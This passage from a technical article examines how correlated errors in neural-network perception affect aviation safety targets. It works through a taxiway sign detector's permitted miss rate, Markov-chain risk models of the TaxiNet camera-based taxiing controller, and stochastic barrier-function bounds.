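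Haze could have a similar effect on a camera-based controller. Suppose that an hour contains 350 chances to fail in clear air, each with a probability of 10⁻¹³, and 10 in haze, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The total is about 10⁻⁹, nearly all of it from the haze. Multiplying the clear-air probability by 360 would give 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too low by a factor of almost 30. The developer has to add up the risks of the separate periods or use the highest failure probability for every chance.

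### Data that would settle the correlation time

One way to estimate the correlation time is to record the controller's errors over many flights and compare each error with later ones. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* does this for satellite signals and fits Gauss–Markov models meant to bound the correlation, not just match its average. For a controller, the recordings must come from real or simulated flights in which the network is steering, because in recordings of a human pilot's flights, the network's mistakes would not affect what its camera saw next.

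These recordings would mostly describe ordinary errors. To learn about large ones, the developer could measure the effective number of chances directly, as *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* does by simulating many one-hour periods and comparing the risk over the hour with the risk at a single moment. Suppose that a simulated controller is more than 5 metres off course in one decision out of ten million, and that this happens at least once in one hour out of 2,000. Then

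*N*ₑ = (1 / 2,000) / 10⁻⁷ = 5,000,

and a deviation of this size lasts about 0.7 seconds on average. About 200,000 simulated hours would include 100 hours with such a deviation, enough for a reasonable estimate.

The developer should then repeat the calculation for deviations of 6, 7 and 8 metres. If the number of chances stays the same or changes steadily, extending the trend to the dangerous limit is reasonable, although it is an assumption. If the number jumps, the larger deviations probably have a different cause. For any failure the developer has already found, such as the one in low sun, a better test is to start the simulator in those conditions many times and record how long the failure lasts.

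When data are lacking, testers can use a pessimistic assumption instead. Blanch, Walter and Liu describe draft tests for ARAIM receivers that use simulated noise with a correlation time of 4 seconds, which they chose because it is close to the worst case. It is short enough that an hour contains many independent chances to fail, but long enough that the receiver cannot average away the noise within the time-to-alert. The worst case for a neural controller would probably be different, and its developer would have to find it by trying several correlation times for the simulated gusts and sensor noise.

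Correlation also means that counting every decision in the test data as an independent test would greatly overstate the evidence. A hundred hours of flight at 50 Hz produce 18 million decisions, but if errors persist for 10 seconds, those hours contain only about 36,000 separate periods. If failures depend on the weather or the position of the sun, the effective number of independent tests may be closer to the number of flights, which is 50 for two-hour flights.

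## An emergency braking system and the error allowed per image

Pai believes that his analysis of the airport sign detector is the first to derive a network's permitted error rate systematically from an aircraft's safety target. He adapted the detector and its failure budget from the case study *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The permitted error rate of one image in ten depends on his assumption that errors in successive images are independent.

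### The system and its target

A camera on the front of the aeroplane films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for a no-entry sign. Conventional software collects the results for 12 images and decides whether a sign is there. If it decides that one is, the system warns the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of his analysis.

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aeroplane travels about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and then needs about 20 metres to stop. If detection has to start 85 metres from the sign, 19 metres remain, which the aeroplane covers in 1.2 seconds. To supply the 12 images in that time, the camera has to take about ten a second, each a metre and a half closer to the sign than the last.

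The pilots are already looking for signs, and the warning is an extra protection in case they are distracted. A missing warning is therefore a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The budget gives the detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, then halves this because an average flight passes two no-entry signs. Pai does not show how the first figure follows from the hourly limit, but it fits his assumption of four-hour flights:

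- whole failure condition: 10⁻³ per hour × 4 hours = 4 × 10⁻³ per flight
- detector's share, one tenth: 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight
- detector's target: 4 × 10⁻⁴ / 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

Pai labels the last figure "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, but it is a rate per sign, because he has already divided by the number of signs. It is also a rate per taxi operation if the aeroplane passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. Anyone who took "per flight" literally would halve the figure again.

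### Six detections out of twelve

The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses therefore mean no warning. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of no warning is

P = Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12,

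where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per sign. This is a quarter of the target. The total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai adopts 0.1 as the requirement and keeps 0.124 as the limit.

Because a failure requires seven misses to coincide, raising the miss rate by a quarter makes the failure rate four times as high. For the same reason, mistakes in the target have little effect on the limit on the miss rate. If the target were 10⁻⁴ per sign, the limit would be 0.111. If the original budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ had been a rate per flight hour, the target would be 8 × 10⁻⁴ per sign and the limit would be 0.154.

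According to Pai, the 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five detections. They used a Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified, and acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. With their values, the binomial formula gives a failure rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which equals the detector's budget before the halving. The two studies may therefore differ partly because Dmitriev and colleagues compared their result with the budget per flight, while Pai used the target per sign. For five detections and a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the highest allowed miss rate would be about 0.17.

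Pai also limits the share of misses in each group of 12 images. He sets the limit at the average plus one standard deviation, which is 0.187, or just over two misses. But a network that independently misses each image with probability 0.1 would miss three or more on 11 percent of signs. It would regularly exceed the limit while meeting the safety target by a wide margin, so the limit makes sense only for an average over many signs.

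### From the miss rate to a test set

Machine learning developers already measure the quantity that Pai derives. For a network that answers yes or no, the generalisation error is the proportion of wrong answers on new data. If every image contains a sign, every wrong answer is a miss, so the requirement becomes a generalisation error of at most 0.124. On test data, Pai asks for a miss rate of at most 0.1, which means a recall (the share of signs detected) of at least 0.9.

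The condition that every image contains a sign matters because if only a tenth of the test images contained one, a network that never reported a sign would miss every sign but have an error rate of just 10 percent.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* treats each input as a separate demand on the network. Here the demand on the system is a whole sign, which supplies 12 inputs, so Pai's method uses the binomial formula to relate the network's error rate to the system's failure rate.

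He also calculates how many test images the developer needs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over independent samples lies far from the true value. To keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ, the number of samples must be at least

ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets δ to 10⁻³ and ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 independent images. Using the whole gap would reduce the number to about 6,600, because it falls with the square of ε. Pai notes that the inequality is conservative and that a normal approximation could give a smaller number. For a miss rate near 0.1 and ε of 0.012, the approximation gives about 6,800 images.

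Whether the images are independent matters more than the choice of formula. If the developer films approaches to signs and uses all 12 images from each, 26,393 images come from only about 2,200 signs. If the system is nearly always right on every image of a sign or wrong on every one, the images count as about 2,200 independent samples, and the tolerance widens from 0.012 to 0.042. A measured miss rate of 0.1 would then be compatible with a true rate of 0.14, which is over the limit.

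Taking one image from each of 26,393 signs would solve this problem, but with similar effort the developer could test the warning directly, without assuming anything about how the images in an approach are related. If the true failure rate were 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, the chance of completing 34,500 independent approaches without a missed warning would be about one in 1,000.

### When the images fail together

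Engineers use the binomial formula for redundant hardware, such as 12 pumps of which any six are enough. The braking system has only one network, which processes 12 images of the same sign in 1.2 seconds, so if snow covers the sign, it does so in every image.

Suppose the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system gives no warning at one sign in ten. That is 500 times the target and 2,000 times the rate if misses were independent across images.

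A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives each sign its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats misses on the 12 images of that sign as independent given that rate. The correlation between misses on two images of the same sign, ρ, measures how much the signs differ in difficulty, from 0 when all are equally hard to 1 when each is either always detected or always missed. The average miss rate is 0.1 throughout the table.

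| Correlation between two images of a sign | Missing warnings per sign | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 220 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of just over 0.01 uses up the whole margin between a miss rate of 10 percent and the 12.4 percent allowed without correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the network would have to miss fewer than about 0.9 percent of images to meet the target.

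The correlation alone does not determine the risk either. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network always misses it, and that the network misses the other signs independently in 10 percent of images. The average miss rate is 10.09 percent, and the correlation between two images is below 0.01. The faded signs alone make the system fail at one sign in 1,000, which is five times the target. A test that measures the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points would not reveal them. To meet the target, no more than about one sign in 6,700 could be this faded.

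Research on self-driving cars supports the concern. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation between detections to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and gives the example of a distant black car that absorbs the sensor's laser pulses. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for automated driving, assumes independence only for some causes of error. Errors caused by rain can be independent from one frame to the next, but those caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car persist. It therefore uses a separate formula for each condition to link single-frame errors to a dangerous sequence.

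The same approach would work for the braking system. The developer would use the binomial formula for signs seen through rain, count every faded sign as a failure, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. The main difficulty would be finding all the lasting conditions.

The driving example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) shows how misleading it can be to multiply the miss probabilities of individual images. The software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10 percent of images independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. No real camera system is likely to be that safe, because a single unfamiliar vehicle could cause all 14 misses.

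Correlation can also make a detector safer than we would expect from its error rate. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided collisions more often as the detection frequency rose, but only up to about 75 percent. Even with a low detection frequency, it could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. Similarly, a sign detector might always miss the sign in the first four images, when it is farthest away, and always detect it in the other eight. Its miss rate would be 33 percent, far over Pai's limit, but it would always warn the crew.

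### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai concedes that successive images from one camera are correlated, but he defends the binomial model with three connected arguments.

He first points out that the model is used only to specify requirements, not to verify them. An engineer may choose a requirement by any reasonable method, as long as the finished system passes a valid test. He argues second that random behaviour lies between the best systematic behaviour, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong, and concludes from this that the requirements are the tolerable worst case. Finally, he says that developers must use correlated data to verify the network against the requirements, because the assumption of independence would matter at that stage.

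The argument about best and worst behaviour does not support his conclusion, because a rate between two extremes is not the worst case. Among networks that miss 10 percent of images on average, the failure rate can be anywhere from zero to 0.17 per sign. An average sign has 1.2 missed images, and a sign goes without a warning only if at least seven of its images are missed, so this can happen to at most 1.2 / 7, or about 17 percent, of signs. A network would reach that figure if it missed exactly seven images of each of those signs and no images of any other sign. The binomial result of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ is close to the favourable end of this range.

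The same count gives a requirement that is safe whatever the correlation. The failure rate can be no higher than 12*p* / 7, so a miss rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one image in 8,600, would always meet the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This true worst-case requirement is roughly 1,000 times stricter than 0.124 and would be needlessly strict for most networks.

The argument from verification is stronger. Pai's list of requirements includes the target that the probability of missing a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the developer tests that requirement on realistic sequences of images, a network that passes is safe enough even if the binomial model is wrong. But the safety claim then depends on the test of whole sequences, and the miss rate per image is only a training goal. If a developer showed only that the miss rate per image was below 0.1, perhaps because a supplier had delivered the network separately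 from the rest of the system, the probability of missing a sign could exceed the target by a factor of several hundred.

His defence therefore supports choosing a first design figure, but not his claim that a network meeting the figure will meet the safety target. This is a practical problem, because the main attraction of a per-image requirement is that developers can check it early on ordinary data sets.

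The developer can check the independence assumption at little expense by measuring the variance of the number of misses per sign. For independent images with a miss rate of 0.1, this variance is 1.08. A correlation of ρ between images multiplies it by 1 + 11ρ, so a correlation of 0.05 raises it by 55 percent and a correlation of 0.01 by 11 percent. With a thousand filmed approaches, the developer could easily detect the first increase and just barely detect the second. But those approaches would include only about one of the faded signs in the earlier example, so the developer would also need to deliberately look for such signs.

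### False alarms and a second network

The calculation covers only taxi operations in which a sign is present, and Pai assumes that nothing else in view resembles one. He says the requirements are too optimistic because the calculation leaves out false alarms, and he suggests extending the binomial model to a multinomial one, which can count several kinds of error at once.

False alarms affect the choice of threshold. In the table, the network wrongly reports a sign in 1 percent of images without one, and the errors are independent. During a ten-minute taxi at ten images a second, the software examines about 6,000 overlapping groups of 12 images. The last column is the union bound over those groups.

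| Detections required out of 12 | Highest miss rate that meets 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | Upper bound on false alerts per taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.083 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Lowering the threshold from six detections to five permits more misses but raises the bound on false alerts 85-fold. These figures also assume that errors are independent from one image to the next. If the network consistently mistakes a certain advertisement for a no-entry sign, the crew will get a false alert whenever they taxi past it, whatever the threshold.

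*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the detector that used two networks to reduce wrong outputs. Different people built the two networks, using different architectures, programming languages and training images. One set of images came from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other from X-Plane. A monitor compared the networks' results and blocked the output if they disagreed about the sign's type or its position in the image.

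This arrangement reduces false alarms but increases misses, because a blocked output gives no warning. The designers set the monitor's threshold to keep the output available more than 95 percent of the time. If the same monitor blocked 5 percent of the detections from a network that missed 10 percent of images, the combined miss rate would be 14.5 percent, which exceeds Pai's limit.

The data for the earlier version also show why a good test result may not carry over to another system. The second network had an average precision of 100 percent on its test set. But the image requirements specified three American airports and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign, whereas the braking system must start detecting signs at 85 metres.

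### Work on requirements since 2025

Pai found that European guidance, the second issue of a concept paper by EASA, did not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from a safety target. EASA has since proposed a third issue for consultation, which extends the guidance to more advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, a training method that developers often use for controllers. Committees at SAE and EUROCAE have also drawn on Pai's ideas.

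*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) addresses how to express requirements for sequences. It extends a tool that turns restricted English sentences into formulas of temporal logic, a notation for how events may follow one another. The paper applies the tool to 21 requirements, 19 of them probabilistic, for an aircraft perception system used in taxiing, take-off and landing. An industrial partner then checked formulas against a mathematical model of the system. A requirement such as "no more than six misses in any 12 images" would suit this method. The outcome of the check would still depend on the model, so a model with independent errors would reproduce Pai's optimistic result.

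*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) deals with correlation more directly. To bound the effect of failed detections on a robot's safety, it filters out extreme cases and then adds a margin for correlation over time. The paper presents the result as a practical guarantee to be confirmed by experiment. For an aircraft, the filtering would be the weak point, because the extreme cases include the faded sign.

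In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues examine an AI-assisted system that aligns an aeroplane with the runway. They build a structured safety argument from explicit premises and assess safety at several levels to find failure conditions specific to AI. In such an argument, the independence of successive images would be a premise that needs supporting evidence.

### The same rule with a stricter target

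A missing warning is a minor failure condition only because the pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign. In their 2023 study, Dmitriev and colleagues assigned development assurance level C, which normally goes with major failure conditions, to the version that warns the crew or brakes automatically. They thought a version for fully autonomous taxiing could need level B or A. The table shows the highest miss rate per image that meets each of three targets under the six-out-of-twelve rule. The target in the middle row is 100 times stricter than Pai's, to match the step from minor to major.

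| Target per sign | Independent images | Correlation of 0.1 | All 12 images fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

If the images are independent, a network that misses one image in 50 meets a target of one failure in a billion signs. A developer could demonstrate that rate with a few thousand images. With a correlation of 0.1, the network could miss only about one image in 20 million, and if all the images fail together, only one in a billion. Assuming independence thus raises the permitted error rate by a factor of up to 20 million, compared with about 600 at Pai's own target.

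The FAA's rules for catastrophic failure conditions also would not let a manufacturer take credit for the 12 images without evidence. The agency does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, and it would probably count seven misses of one sign by one network as a single failure. Averaging over more images would not help, but a second source of information, such as the aeroplane's satellite position on a map of the airport, could still warn the crew about a sign that the camera cannot read.

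## Camera-guided taxiing and errors that persist

When the braking system's network misses a sign, the aeroplane carries on as before and the camera gets closer to the sign. But when a network steers, each wrong output moves the aeroplane and so changes the next image. A series of errors can take the aeroplane to the edge of the taxiway, where the images differ from most of the training data and further errors become more likely.

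TaxiNet, an experimental network developed by Boeing, has become a common test case for calculating the risk of a whole taxi run. It uses one camera image to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller then uses these two estimates to steer.

### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues gave an early probabilistic analysis of the complete loop. They defined two failures: moving more than 8 metres from the centreline, and turning more than 35 degrees away from it. The camera and the network were too complicated to model directly, so they replaced both with a table of measured errors.

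1. They divided the aeroplane's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. This gives 15 states.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its estimates for each true position and heading. Of 7,035 images taken while the aeroplane pointed straight ahead, the network put 67.5 percent in the correct band, 30.4 percent in the left band and 2.1 percent in the right.
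3. They treated these shares as probabilities and combined them with the controller's rules and a simple model of the aeroplane's movement. The result is the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.
4. They added failure states that the aeroplane cannot leave.

This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. When the aeroplane is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network often mistakes its heading for a left turn and the controller steers right, so the aeroplane turns right on about 27 percent of such steps. It cannot fail on the next step from this state, whatever the network outputs. When the aeroplane is in the band farthest to the right and pointing right, the probability of failing on the next step is about 20 percent.

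The network's accuracy also depends on where its earlier outputs have taken the aeroplane. The network identifies the correct position band in 84 percent of images from the centre, but in only 36 percent from the far right and 25 percent from the far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because the aeroplane mostly follows the centreline in the training data.

### The failure probability of the chain

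Let *x* be a row of starting probabilities for the safe states, and let *A* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one safe state to another in one step. Multiplying *x* by *A* repeatedly shows how much probability remains in the safe states, so

P(failure within *N* steps) = 1 − *x* *A*ᴺ **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones that adds up what remains. After the first few steps, the remaining probability shrinks by nearly the same factor λ each time, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. The long-run failure rate per step is therefore 1 − λ. For a 50 Hz controller with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 1 − λ can be at most 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The union bound gave the same figure for wrong decisions, but here it limits how often the aeroplane fails, and the network itself may be wrong far more often.

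Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from simulations. They present the results as graphs, but their published model is small enough to solve directly. Solving it gives a probability of about 0.47 that an aeroplane starting on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, fails within 29 steps. In slightly more than half of these failures it turns too far, and in the rest it leaves the taxiway. The long-run failure rate is about 0.023 per step, or one failure every 44 steps.

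The model doesn't define a step in seconds. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second and a heading error of 23 degrees, crossing one band would take about 1.6 seconds, so 44 steps would last a little over a minute. A real aeroplane would not necessarily perform this badly, because the model's bands are coarse and its controller can only go straight or make a large turn.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal activity matches patterns linked to large errors. It rejected 17.9 percent of the images. With the guard, the probability of failure within 29 steps fell to about 0.27 and the long-run rate to about 0.012 per step.

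After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model treats the rejections as independent, so the probability of giving up is 0.179¹⁰, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per step. This figure is probably much too low, because whatever made one image unusable, such as glare, would often still be there for the next nine.

The error rates in the measured table are uncertain. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the model. But a true rate as high as one in 700 could also have produced no errors in that many images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but the computation was so slow that they could do this for only the first three steps.

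### Taxiing in bright and dark conditions

The 2023 model treats each image as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so in effect the light can change completely from one step to the next. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and built a chain for each. TaxiNet's heading estimate was in the correct band for 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones.

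The table gives the failure probability over 40 steps. The aeroplane starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 0.9, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remainder. In the last row, the light changes at random on every step.

| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
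| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Random | Random | 0.307 |

The order of the dark and bright periods matters, because an aeroplane that has taxied in the dark is often off-centre when the bright period begins. Multiplying the survival probabilities for each period would miss this effect if each were measured with the aeroplane starting on the centreline.

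Over the same 40 steps, the 2023 model gives about 0.58, compared with 0.307 in the last row. Part of the difference is probably because the 2023 model assumes that errors in position and heading in a single image are independent, while Watson and colleagues counted how often each pair of errors occurred together.

Judging from TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70 percent, about 43 percent of the images were bright. If each taxi run took place entirely in one kind of light, the average failure probability would be

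0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551 ≈ 0.33,

which is close to the 0.307 for light that changes on every step. Persistent darkness thus hardly affects the average here, although it makes the risk on a dark run 18 times that on a bright one. The reason is that two or three errors are enough to cause a failure in this model. If failure required a long run of errors, persistence would matter much more.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer journeys. If each block of 20 steps fails with probability at most ε, then *k* blocks fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule holds only if an aeroplane that survives a block ends it in a position that meets the rule's starting condition. For bright light they proved this with ε = 0.01, so the bound for 64 blocks is 0.47. For any mixture of bright and dark blocks, ε is 0.306 and the bound reaches 0.97 after ten blocks. They caution that the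 high error probabilities come from highly simplified models, and they expect more accurate models to give lower ones.

### Twenty-five wrong outputs in a row

Suppose that the 50 Hz controller in the running example endangers the aeroplane only if it produces 25 consecutive wrong outputs, which takes half a second. One output in 1,000 is wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that 25 particular outputs are all wrong is

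0.001²⁵ = 10⁻⁷⁵.

An hour has 180,000 steps, so the expected number of failures is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ per hour, and the controller exceeds any practical safety requirement.

Now suppose that each error is followed by another with a probability of 0.9. An error then lasts for ten outputs on average. For the overall error rate to stay at one in 1,000, new errors must begin ten times less often, on one step in 10,000. A run that has begun reaches 25 outputs if 24 more errors follow the first, so the failure rate is

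10⁻⁴ × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁶ per step,

or about 1.4 failures per hour. Over a 20-second landing, the probability of failure is about 0.8 percent.

This is also a Markov chain. Each safe state is the number of consecutive wrong outputs so far, from 0 to 24. The table shows how the result depends on persistence when the error rate per decision is fixed at one in 1,000.

| Probability that another error follows | Average length of a run of errors | Expected failures per hour |
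|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 output | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.35 | 1.5 outputs | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 2 outputs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.8 | 5 outputs | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 outputs | 1.4 |
| 0.96 | 25 outputs | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 outputs | 0.18 |

The risk is highest when runs of wrong outputs average 25 outputs, the minimum needed to cause a failure. When errors persist longer, the same number of wrong outputs forms fewer runs, and each run still causes only one failure.

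The tolerable error rate also varies widely with persistence. If errors are independent, about 27 percent of outputs could be wrong and the controller would still meet the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. With a persistence of 0.9, the tolerable error rate falls to 7 × 10⁻¹³.

A developer can measure persistence by recording outputs in sequence. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about five and a half hours of operation would contain 1,000 errors, enough to estimate a persistence of 0.9 to within about two percentage points. But most of those errors would belong to short runs, and persistence may differ in longer runs because the aeroplane has moved. Suppose that after a first error and 12 more, the aeroplane is so far off course that the probability of another error rises from 0.9 to 0.99. If runs begin as often as before, the failure rate roughly triples to 4.5 per hour.

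### Bounding a whole episode directly

A Markov chain with a few states is easy to solve, but an aeroplane's position, speed and heading vary continuously. A stochastic barrier function can bound the risk of a whole episode without following every possible path. It assigns each state *s* a number B(*s*), which works as a score for danger. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) lists the standard conditions, which in their simplest form are these:

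- B is never negative
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- B is at most η in every starting state
- from any safe state, the expected value of B rises by at most *c* in one step.

If all four conditions hold, then

P(failure within *N* steps) ≤ η + *cN*.

This holds because we can stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, or after *N* steps if it never does. The expected score at that point is at most η + *cN*, because the score starts at no more than η and rises by at most *c* per step on average. Every failed run ends with a score of at least 1, and no run has a negative score, so the probability of failure is at most the expected final score.

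For the controller with persistent errors, the score is 0 after a correct output and 0.9²⁵⁻ʲ after *j* wrong outputs in a row, so it reaches 1 at the 25th. After a wrong output, the expected score does not change, because the score is divided by 0.9 with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops to 0. After a correct output, the expected score rises by 10⁻⁴ × 0.9²⁴, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶. This increase is *c*, so with η = 0 the bound for a 1,000-step landing is 0.008, almost exactly the true probability.

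With η = 0, *c* could be at most 10⁻¹² for the 1,000-step landing and 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for an hour of 180,000 steps to keep the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Both limits would be halved if the starting states used half of the 10⁻⁹ allowance. The controller's actual *c* is eight million times the 10⁻¹² limit for the landing.

The score in this example depends on the number of errors so far. If an analyst left the errors out of the state and assumed the outputs were independent, the calculated *c* would be far too small. A barrier function for TaxiNet would likewise have to include the light in the state, because darkness at one step makes darkness at the next more likely.

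A badly chosen function can also make a safe system look dangerous. Suppose an aeroplane's steering removes 2 percent of its sideways deviation at each step, while gusts add random deviations of about 1 centimetre. The deviation then stays around 5 centimetres, and the edge is 10 metres away. If the function is the square of the deviation divided by the square of 10 metres, *c* is 10⁻⁶ and the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.001, even though the aeroplane would practically never reach the edge. A function that stays near zero until the aeroplane is close to the edge gives a much smaller bound. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) trains a second neural network as the function, which allows more freedom than a simple formula.

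Researchers have also relaxed the conditions. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) allows a more general limit on the expected rise, which includes a constant *c* as a special case. The resulting bounds are never worse, and they are often better in noisy systems. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the function change with time. This can tighten the bound because a given deviation is less dangerous with one second left than with twenty.

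### When the bound does not grow with time

If *c* is zero, the expected score never rises, which makes the score a supermartingale. The bound is then η for any number of steps, so a function with η = 10⁻⁹ would give the same bound for a landing as for an hour.

Such a function may not exist for a controller that must operate indefinitely. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as in a Gaussian model of gusts, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe region with probability 1. No bound below 1 on the probability of leaving can then hold forever, so the analyst has to choose a time limit.

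An episode with a definite end avoids this problem. An aeroplane taxiing to its stand is no longer at risk of leaving the taxiway once it has parked. Researchers call the function a certificate in this setting, and its expected score only has to keep falling until the aeroplane reaches its goal.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for neural controllers. Its certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/δ in unsafe states, where δ is the permitted failure probability. Multiplying the certificate by δ gives a barrier function with η = δ and *c* = 0.

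One network controls the system and another represents the certificate. A verifier divides the possible states into small cells and checks the certificate's conditions at one point in each. It also calculates how sharply the networks' outputs can change between nearby states, so that a pass at that point holds for the whole cell. If a cell fails, the verifier divides it further or sends it back as an example for more training, which may change the controller as well as the certificate.

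For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the certificate has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Such a steep function requires very small cells. Badings and colleagues therefore trained the network to represent the certificate's logarithm, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the logarithm would have to rise to 20.7.

### Bounds for neural controllers compared with 10⁻⁹

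Badings and colleagues verified a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ on all four of their problems with two state variables, including a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, in an average of under three minutes each. With three variables, they verified the same bound on one problem but only 10⁻⁴ on a simulated robot. In preliminary tests with four variables, they verified 10⁻⁴ within 90 minutes in half of the attempts.

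These bounds apply to a whole run from start to goal. If the run were a landing, a bound of 10⁻⁶ would be 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. It could still be useful in a design with a backup that fails independently at most once in 1,000 uses, since the combined bound would be 10⁻⁹. A tighter bound for the network alone may also be possible, because reducing the permitted failure probability from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ on the pendulum problem increased computing time by only about 60 percent.

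The number of variables is a greater obstacle. A model of an aeroplane usually needs at least six variables for its position and orientation and six more for their rates of change. The controllers in these tests also receive the exact state, whereas a camera-based controller receives thousands of pixels.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train a controller and its certificate together, using the proof's conditions to guide training. Their method gives full guarantees for systems with up to five variables. For systems with ten or more, they offer a weaker guarantee, based on samples, that with high confidence the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. This exception would be a serious weakness if a target of 10⁻⁹ depended on the guarantee, because the developer measures the size of the excluded part by drawing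 states at random, and the controller might steer into it far more often than random sampling would suggest.

*LUCID* (2025) presents a tool that builds barrier functions from recorded data when no model of the system is available. The test systems include a car that a neural network steers past another vehicle. In simulations from selected starting points, the systems were safe about 95 to 100 percent of the time. For two of them, the tool used 1,000 samples to bound the risk over five steps, which would be a tenth of a second at 50 Hz. The guarantee covers only the distribution of the recorded data, so it does not account for rare disturbances missing from the samples.

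### Proofs that cover every generated image

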